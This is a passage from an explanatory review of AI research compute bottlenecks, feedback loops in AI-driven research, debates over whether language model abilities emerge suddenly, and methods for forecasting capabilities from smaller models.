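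Companies' spending also shows how much of AI development is building and testing. Before the final training run, companies pay for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, tests of which ideas work, and models that they never release, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and others that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing a model.

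The 10% figure may overstate how many operations go into experiments because it measures spending, which Epoch AI estimated from media reports. Epoch AI notes that the same money buys fewer operations in experiments than in a final run, because the chips sit idle more often while researchers wait between runs or fix bugs.

Companies that copy others' methods still pay for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai follow the leading developers and can read much of what others publish, but Epoch AI points out that they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A published method rarely includes everything a team needs to make it work in its own model.

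### Could AI researchers manage with the same compute?

If AI systems could do the work of researchers, a company could run thousands of them at once. They would still have to share the chips available for experiments. How much they could achieve depends on whether more thought can replace more experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

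F = (g × K^s + (1 − g) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here g is the weight of compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and a company gets 1,000 times as much labour with the same compute. The result depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 (labour is useless without more experiments) | none |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 32× |
| 2.58 | 330× |

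Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Wages had fallen as a share of research spending. In one model, companies choose between labour and compute, which had become much cheaper relative to wages. They had shifted their spending toward compute, which implies that it can replace labour, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. The other model replaces compute with the number of experiments at the scale of the best current models. The cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages, but companies had still spent a larger share on them, which implies that labour couldn't replace them, and the estimate was near zero.

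So the same history supports either conclusion, depending on whether researchers need large experiments or just a lot of computation. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that research compute was nine times training compute that year, probably because it counts training runs that never led to a product as experiments. The exact ratio would not affect σ if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate of σ could be badly wrong.

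Lourie and colleagues' work bears on this disagreement because if researchers can learn as much from an experiment that uses a thousandth of the compute, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. AI systems that were better than people at designing and interpreting small tests could ease the bottleneck without new chips. But a thousand such systems may repeat each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this by assuming that doubling the amount of parallel research less than doubles the rate of progress. Its model leaves out limits on experiment compute, so it can't show whether those limits would stop the process.

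### The strength of the feedback loop

Better methods produce better models, which can help find more methods. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this loop would keep accelerating without additional people or chips:

return to research × research gain per point of capability × points gained from efficiency > 1

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each seem to have grown about threefold a year, so they set the return to research at 1. The last term is about 6.5, so a 10% improvement in efficiency adds around 0.6 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

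At 9%, a 10% gain in efficiency makes research a little under 6% more productive. That leads to a further efficiency gain of the same size, then one of about 3%, with each later gain smaller still. Including the first, the gains total more than 20%. A feedback loop can therefore speed up progress considerably without sustaining itself.

The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic progress is 3× a year, but that rate is uncertain. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the current estimate would already exceed. At the 1.5× a year for small-scale training that Cunningham and colleagues cite from Gundlach's work, it rises to about 42%. The lower rate may be the better guide if training compute can't grow, because scale-dependent methods would then stop becoming more valuable.

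Forecasts differ accordingly. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to conclude that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance to an efficiency gain as extreme as 100,000-fold within a year. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that a shortage of data, compute or experiments could end an acceleration, but that none of the evidence for this is overwhelming.

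### What AI researchers have done so far

In direct tests, AI agents have been better at carrying out research than at finding important new methods. In the training contest, METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the program and a budget of up to $10,000. At METR's estimate of human costs, that would pay for about a 4% improvement. The Decoder reported that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks low-hanging fruit. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

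The developers' own measures are more impressive, but all are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic staff who felt roughly four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and company figures showing that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that wrote short snippets to agents that edit whole files. At OpenAI, the typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Lines of code and spending measure activity, not how many of the resulting ideas improved a model.

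METR's later examination of Anthropic is stronger evidence. METR attributed most of a near-doubling in the pace of progress to the company's use of its own models, though this estimate was very uncertain. It also doesn't show that AI researchers can do without experiments, because Anthropic's researchers still had large amounts of compute to run them on.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. Progress could therefore speed up briefly and then stall. If half of a training run's compute goes into a part that AI can improve, reducing that part's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Further gains would have to come from the other half, where testing an idea may require a large experiment.

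## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

Researchers use "emergence" for at least four different claims about a model's abilities. The weakest is that an ability is absent in small models and present in large ones. Some researchers also mean that it appears suddenly, with scores staying near zero or chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rising steeply over a narrow one. Others mean that nobody could have predicted the ability from smaller models. Still others mean that developers never trained the model for it, as when a network built to predict web text can add numbers.

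An ability can be sudden, unpredicted or unintended without being all three. Water boils suddenly, but at a predictable temperature. A test score might rise slowly as models grow and still surprise everyone because nobody had thought to run the test. Developers may also deliberately train models on arithmetic and see no success below a certain size. So evidence that abilities grow gradually doesn't show that anyone can make the forecasts safety planners need.

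### The reports of 2022

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's average loss falls predictably with scale, but its skill at a particular task may change unpredictably, as developers at Anthropic and elsewhere had noticed. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. On the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. A family of Google models that wrote computer programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when the parameter count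 doubled.

Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather, since a season's average temperature is much easier to predict than the temperature on one day. Any single task accounts for a tiny part of the text a model can produce, so performance on that task can change quickly while the average over all text barely moves.

They also described abilities that stay unknown because nobody has asked for them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. The finished model already had this ability, and the surprise came from how people used it.

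A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition most later authors quote, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating the scores of smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability. They collected dozens of cases from earlier work, most of them from few-shot prompting, in which a researcher shows the model a few solved examples before a new question, without further training. The table gives the smallest model in each family that did clearly better than chance or, in the last two rows, that benefited from writing out its steps.

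| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
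| Mathematics word problems, with written steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding eight-digit numbers, with written steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Experts can misjudge why a model lacks an ability. On the word-meaning test, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. They proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the ordinary one-directional design and scored above chance once it was large enough.

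The size at which an ability appears varies between models. On one set of arithmetic problems, LaMDA needed about five times as much training compute as GPT-3 to score above zero. Wei and colleagues also found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. They suggested that better data and architectural changes might explain this. Following written instructions seemed at first to need 68 billion parameters, but another team soon achieved something similar with 11 billion. A threshold measured in models built and trained one way is therefore only a rough guide to the threshold in models built and trained differently.

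### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens, and the model gets each token wrong with probability e. If the errors are independent and only a perfect answer counts, then:

chance of success = (1 − e)^L

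The table applies this to a ten-token answer and five models, each with half the error rate of the one before.

| Error rate per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2 | 11% |
| 10% | 1 | 35% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 2.5% | 0.25 | 78% |

The models improve by the same factor each time, but on the all-or-nothing score the weakest one seems unable to do the task.

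A small test makes this worse. If the true success rate is 0.6% and the test has 100 questions, the model gets every question wrong about 55% of the time, and a researcher might conclude that the ability is absent. With 1,000 questions, the chance of a zero score falls to about 0.2%.

Multiple-choice tests have a different cutoff, because a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20%, and larger versions give it 25%, 30% and 35%, while the most likely wrong option stays at 32%. Only the largest model gets credit, although the probability of the right option rose by five percentage points each time.

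Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance seemed to jump with size when only exact answers counted, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. They also wrote extra test questions and found that even the smallest model answered correctly more often than chance.

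They then looked at BIG-bench, which scores its tasks in 39 main ways, and found signs of sudden jumps under at most five of them. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two methods, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would mean less if most of the tasks used those two methods anyway. For a more direct test, they took tasks on which LaMDA had seemed to jump under multiple-choice scoring. The jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

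The team also produced jumps on purpose. They trained simple image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

Chance could produce a few more apparent jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues report that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families. That makes around 88,000 combinations, and someone who searches all of them will probably find some steep rises that are due to chance.

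In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer said that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." He and his colleagues were more careful in the paper, where they wrote that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their work had shown only that some of the claimed ones seem to be products of researchers' analysis.

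### What the scoring explanation leaves open

People usually need the whole answer to be right. An invoice with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong, and one bad character can stop a program from running. For someone who wants to use the model or worries about its misuse, a rise in whole-answer accuracy from 0.6% to 60% is a real change, even if the error per token fell smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to score a task depends on what people want from it.

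Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they called scoring without partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where the model only has to choose among fixed options. The smoother measure also did not explain why scores rose when they did or predict the scale at which they would rise next.

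The formula explains only part of the jump in GPT-3's addition scores. If the answer to a three-digit sum is treated as three separate digits, the rise in success from 8% to 80% as the model grew 13-fold means that its accuracy per digit rose from about 43% to 93%. The loss per digit therefore fell by a factor of about 11, whereas under Kaplan's scaling law the same growth lowers the average loss on ordinary text by less than a fifth. So exact scoring exaggerated the jump, but the model also improved much faster at addition than at predicting text, and nobody could have predicted that from the overall scaling law.

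A smooth curve drawn after the results are in doesn't show that they could have been forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues had all four GPT-3 models to test, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. A developer who has only the small models must guess how the curve continues, and exact scoring magnifies errors in that guess. If she expects an error rate of 5% per token and the new model's rate is 10%, its score is 35% instead of 60% on a ten-token task, and 0.5% instead of 8% on a fifty-token task. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues' work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

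### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 tasks at many points during training. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. An ability that seems to require a large model may therefore appear in any model with a low enough loss, including a small one trained for longer.

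On eight of the tasks, such as reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were exam questions and mathematics word problems, each in English and Chinese.

To check whether the scoring method had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the correct exam answer. This also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argued that this did not show any ability to identify correct answers. A model that always puts 100% on a randomly chosen option out of four has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give every option 25%, its score falls to 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the correct answer.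 The models scored below 0.75 only after passing the threshold. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA's Brier scores could likewise have come from the models only becoming less overconfident.

This is good evidence that some abilities are absent above a certain loss and present below it, and that the rise can't be predicted from the flat line of chance scores before it. It is weaker evidence that abilities appear suddenly, because the scores climbed gradually after the threshold. Du and colleagues applied the smoother measures to the exam questions but not to the mathematics problems. The value of 2.2 also depends on their text and tokenizer, so another developer can't use it to predict when a different model will pass the same exams. Du and colleagues do not claim that new thresholds will appear at larger scales.

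### What can form abruptly inside a network

Researchers have examined the insides of small networks to see whether anything there changes as abruptly as the scores do. One of the best-known mechanisms they have found is the induction head, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Kowalczyk" and "Ada" appears again later. An attention unit in an early layer has marked each token with the one before it, so the start of "Kowalczyk" is marked "Ada". A unit in a later layer finds the token with that mark and makes it the likely continuation. This works even if the name never appeared in the training data.

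The mechanism needs both parts because the later unit relies on information that the earlier one adds. In the Anthropic experiments, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, while the models rapidly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. Learning from examples in a prompt depends on this skill. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a study arguing that many supposedly emergent abilities come from a predictable improvement in using such examples, combined with training to follow instructions. It also cites a case in which a network's loss dropped suddenly as the network formed an internal representation of grammar.

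A related effect, called grokking, appears in small networks trained on puzzles such as clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network soon memorises the training examples but does no better than chance on new ones. Much later, it begins to answer the new ones correctly too. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined such a network in 2023 and found that the mechanism behind the correct answers had developed gradually while the test score was flat. The score jumped only after this mechanism had become strong and the network had lost much of what it had memorised.

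A sudden rise in the score can follow slow progress that an ordinary test doesn't detect. Nanda and colleagues could measure that progress because they had already worked out how the trained network did the calculation. Developers don't have that kind of knowledge about an ability they haven't yet identified.

Both examples concern changes during a single training run, so they don't prove that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Du and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of change may be connected. A large model is far from memorising all its training data, but it may already have learned some patterns in it very well, such as addition, and so go through something like grokking on those patterns alone.

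Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that many such steps could add up to a smooth scaling law. In their model, a network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and each missing skill adds the same penalty whenever the text calls for it. A network that has learned the first n skills then has a remaining loss of:

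remaining loss ∝ Σ k^−(1+a) over all k > n ≈ n^−a / a

This is a power law. If a is 0.5, a network with 100 times as many skills has one tenth as much remaining loss. The loss curve looks smooth even though each skill appeared in one step.

Scores on particular tasks can rise suddenly while the loss barely changes. If a task requires the skills ranked 2,000, 9,000 and 40,000, the network fails until it acquires the last of these. Acquiring that skill lowers its remaining loss by only about one part in 80,000, which is too little to notice on a chart. Scores on a broad exam that draws on thousands of skills would rise much more steadily.

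Schaeffer and colleagues call this hypothesis very interesting but say that nobody yet knows whether language divides into such units, or whether the units cause emergent abilities. They also accept that some abilities may appear suddenly while others only seem to because of how they are scored.

### Luck between training runs

Most scaling charts show one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models handled the longer numbers well and others badly, with few in between.

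The share of training runs that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew. Suppose failed runs score 5%, successful runs score 90%, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% at four increasing sizes. The average score rises evenly, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 47.5% and 64.5%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size will see only scores of 5% and 90%, and the size at which the ability seems to emerge will depend on luck. Zhao and colleagues found some random seeds that gave a smooth trend and others that gave a jump, with the same data and settings.

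Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, so exact scoring didn't create the groups. They also found a minimum size. In the series where they varied depth, no model with fewer than three layers learned to handle longer numbers, but some runs with three layers did very well. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size could put the minimum too high.

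Training a large language model dozens of times would cost too much, so the team took two existing models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and made 80 versions of each by resetting the last layers to random values. They then continued training each version on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Versions of the smaller model again split into two groups, with some scoring close to 0% because they failed to give a valid option and others scoring 25% or more. All versions of the larger model scored around the level of guessing or above.

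Here the split was mostly in whether models learned to answer in the required format. Du and colleagues' threshold on exam questions could partly reflect the same thing, although their mathematics problems weren't multiple-choice. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to the largest models, because Zhao and colleagues reset only part of each network and developers don't train dozens of copies of a leading model. However, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing one of a neural network's initial weights by about 10⁻¹⁰ affected the outcome as much as choosing all the weights anew.

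If the results do carry over, a developer would have to forecast both the chance that a training run produces each ability and the score if it does. The developer would then see only one outcome, and could not tell from it whether the forecast was good.

### When larger models do worse

Some scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. The TruthfulQA benchmark contains questions that many people answer wrongly because of common myths. Wei and colleagues report that larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat these myths. A model that gets better at predicting what people write also gets better at predicting their mistakes, so its loss can improve while its answers get worse. Larger models also memorise more of their training data, which can include private information.

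In other cases the score falls and then recovers as models get larger, in a U-shaped curve. For example, a medium-sized model might answer a question wrongly by repeating a popular saying. A small model avoids this mistake because it has not learned the saying, and a large one because it can interpret the question correctly. The effect of a training method can also depend on model size. In one study that Wei and colleagues describe, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with about 100 billion.

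TruthfulQA may be another example, since the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance on a multiple-choice version. But Gopher is a different model family, and the original test used questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, so its results and GPT-3's don't form a single curve.

Random variation between training runs can also make average scores fall temporarily as models grow. Zhao and colleagues found this in some size ranges when they trained small models to count. Successful runs kept improving with size in those ranges, but fewer runs succeeded.

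Extrapolation is less reliable when a score falls before rising than when it starts out flat. A developer who sees only chance scores knows that the data contain little information, but one who sees a steady decline may confidently predict further decline just before the score starts to rise.

### Emergence in complexity science

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling any of these jumps emergence. In the study of complex systems, the word means that a system has organised itself so that a much simpler description can predict what it does. For example, an engineer can predict a fluid's flow from a few quantities such as pressure and density, without tracking each molecule. Such organisation needn't arise suddenly. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reviews the idea across the sciences and takes novelty as its defining feature, where the whole has a property its parts lack, such as the wetness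 of water. He adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

A sudden improvement can also happen without emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only once the programmer has added its last control loop. Its performance then jumps, but nobody would say the program has organised itself in a new way. They think a language model may be similar, because training adjusts each of its parameters using enormous amounts of human text. They would call its improvement emergent only if researchers found new, simpler structures inside the network that explained it.

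They have the same doubt about abilities that developers never trained for, such as analogical or legal reasoning. To call these emergent, a researcher would have to show that the model wasn't relying on similar examples in its training data, but developers usually keep that data secret.

The closest Krakauer and colleagues come to an example without any scaling is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. A later study described this representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, so it may be less compact than it first seemed. Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves.

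Havlík argues the opposite, that abilities in neural networks are truly emergent. A network can recognise a cat in a picture it has never seen, but none of its units can do this alone, and nobody can derive the ability by studying the units one by one. He thinks the arguments about scoring and loss thresholds miss this point. He has a good case by McKenzie's standard of novelty. But recognising cats would count as emergent in this sense even if it had improved slowly and exactly as forecast, so his argument doesn't help predict what the next model will be able to do.

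The stricter definition is more useful for that purpose, even though an ability that doesn't meet it could be just as dangerous. It leads researchers to look inside the network, where a new mechanism may be developing before any test score changes, as in grokking.

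## Methods for predicting an ability before the large model is trained

To forecast what a large model will be able to do, a developer usually trains a series of smaller models with the same recipe, tests them, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the large model's size. Researchers call such a series a scaling ladder. Methods differ mainly in what the developer measures on the small models and how the developer handles tasks those models can't do at all.

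OpenAI made a well-known early forecast of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, then fitted a power law to their results and extended it to GPT-4. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that pass its tests. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so small models can show progress while they still fail almost every time. The average followed a smooth trend, but OpenAI noted that results on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

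### From compute to loss to accuracy

Meta used two steps for Llama 3. Its researchers first related training compute to the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. A typical two-stage forecast uses these formulas:

L = E + A/C^α

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

C is training compute and L is the loss on the correct answers. In the second formula, b is the accuracy of guessing, a + b is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between those two, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises. The developer fits both curves to small models, then uses the first to predict the large model's loss from its compute and the second to predict its accuracy from that loss. Loss is a useful middle step because it falls smoothly even in models whose accuracy hasn't yet started to rise.

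However, the second curve can magnify an error in the first. Suppose guessing gives 25%, the highest possible accuracy is 100%, L₀ is 1.00 and k is 10. If the developer forecasts a loss of 0.95 and the large model reaches 1.00, the loss forecast is 5% too low, but the accuracy forecast is 72% and the model scores 62.5%.

The method also suits some tests better than others. On a multiple-choice test, the developer can measure the probability the model gives to the right option. When the task is to write a program or a long proof, many answers may be correct, so it is less clear which loss to use.

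### Why models with equal loss can differ in ability

A two-stage forecast assumes that each level of loss corresponds to one level of accuracy. Du and colleagues found that this was roughly true for models trained on the same text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested which changes to the training recipe would break a similar link between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

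They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Some were transformers and others used Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Checkpoints trained on the same data fell close to one curve:

L_test ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

Here L_text is the loss on general text, L_test is the loss on the correct answers, each E is the lowest loss that training on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted. Switching from a transformer to Mamba barely shifted the curve. Changing the tokenizer usually shifted it only slightly, and model size and optimiser settings had little or no effect. Changing the training data shifted it a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted it slightly.

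Two models with the same loss can differ in ability because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. A model trained on textbooks might predict chemistry explanations well and forum arguments badly, while one trained on forums might do the reverse. Their average losses could be equal, but the first model would probably do better on a chemistry exam.

The curve predicts a loss, which still has to be converted into a score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the losses of one series of Mamba models followed the curve closely, but the models never scored above chance.

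Loss on ordinary web text is a weak predictor of ability when comparing models trained on different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by this loss and compared the ranking with the models' scores on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

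The result can also depend on which text is used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner on a conversational reading test when they measured the loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when they measured it on computer code.

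### How many tasks follow a simple trend

Lourie and colleagues also checked how often scores on individual tasks improve predictably. They took results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024 for 46 tasks and looked for a close fit to a formula of this kind:

score = a × e^(cL) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a trend. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Many of these tasks came from well-known benchmarks.

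The 39% is the share of tasks that one simple type of formula fit in one set of experiments. Some of the failures may come from how those experiments were set up. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a second collection of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses, did show one. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but rose smoothly in the second collection. The two teams had used different architectures and test formats, including different numbers of answer options. One benchmark was left out because its software had marked the wrong answers as correct.

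Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement may make more tasks predictable, and that their two sources of data could share biases. But the finding is still a good reason to check each task for a trend before relying on one.

Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of tasks, but an average says little about any one dangerous skill.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

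Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though the model only has to choose from a short list. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve benchmarks to trace how the scoring causes this.

The scoring software starts with the probability the model gives each answer option, out of everything it could write next. It then ignores all other continuations and rescales the options' probabilities so that they add up to 100%. It counts the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

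On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer rose steadily with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. Only 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong after the probabilities were rescaled to sum to one across the answer choices. The share fell further when the model's top choice was marked right or wrong.

A perfect forecast of the probability a model will give the right option is not enough to predict whether it will answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The result also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Suppose it gives the right one of four options a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if the other 60% is split evenly, with 20% for each wrong option, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets the full 60%.

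Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes whether the model answers correctly only if one of them has a probability close to the right option's. A developer would need to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, which offers some hope of doing this. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

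The Brier score, which Schaeffer had earlier used to smooth out apparent jumps in ability, did not solve the prediction problem because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers.

### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues got better results by leaving out the loss. If Q is accuracy and C is training compute, their formula is:

−ln Q = A/C^α

This formula can produce an S-shaped rise with only two fitted numbers. For example, suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ operations scores 20% and α is 0.2. The formula then gives about 2% at 10¹⁸ operations, 53% at 10²² and 77% at 10²⁴. On multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero:

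Q′ = (Q − Q_guess) / (1 − Q_guess)

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to runs that used up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

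In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-stage method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. A more flexible direct formula that let the trend bend fitted the small models more closely but predicted the large ones slightly worse, with an average error of 2.0 points.

These errors look small next to the 39% result, but the two studies tested different things. Krajewski and colleagues used one carefully tuned recipe and twelve popular benchmarks. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores are mostly noise. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. So a developer who changes the data mixture has to fit the formula again.

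The basic formula also requires every model in the ladder to have the same ratio of text to parameters. To compare models with different ratios, the team adapted Hoffmann's loss formula, with N parameters and D training tokens:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This version's predictions were off by 1.8 points on average for runs with more compute or more text per parameter than those used to fit it. It has no irreducible term, so it implies that a large enough model would answer every question correctly. That can't be right for a benchmark with mistakes in its answer key, and the team offers another version with a lower accuracy ceiling for such benchmarks.

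### When small models score near zero

A direct forecast is of little use if every small model fails. Suppose three models score 0%, 1% and 0% on a set of problems. Many curves fit those scores closely, and some rise to 90% at the next model size while others stay at zero.

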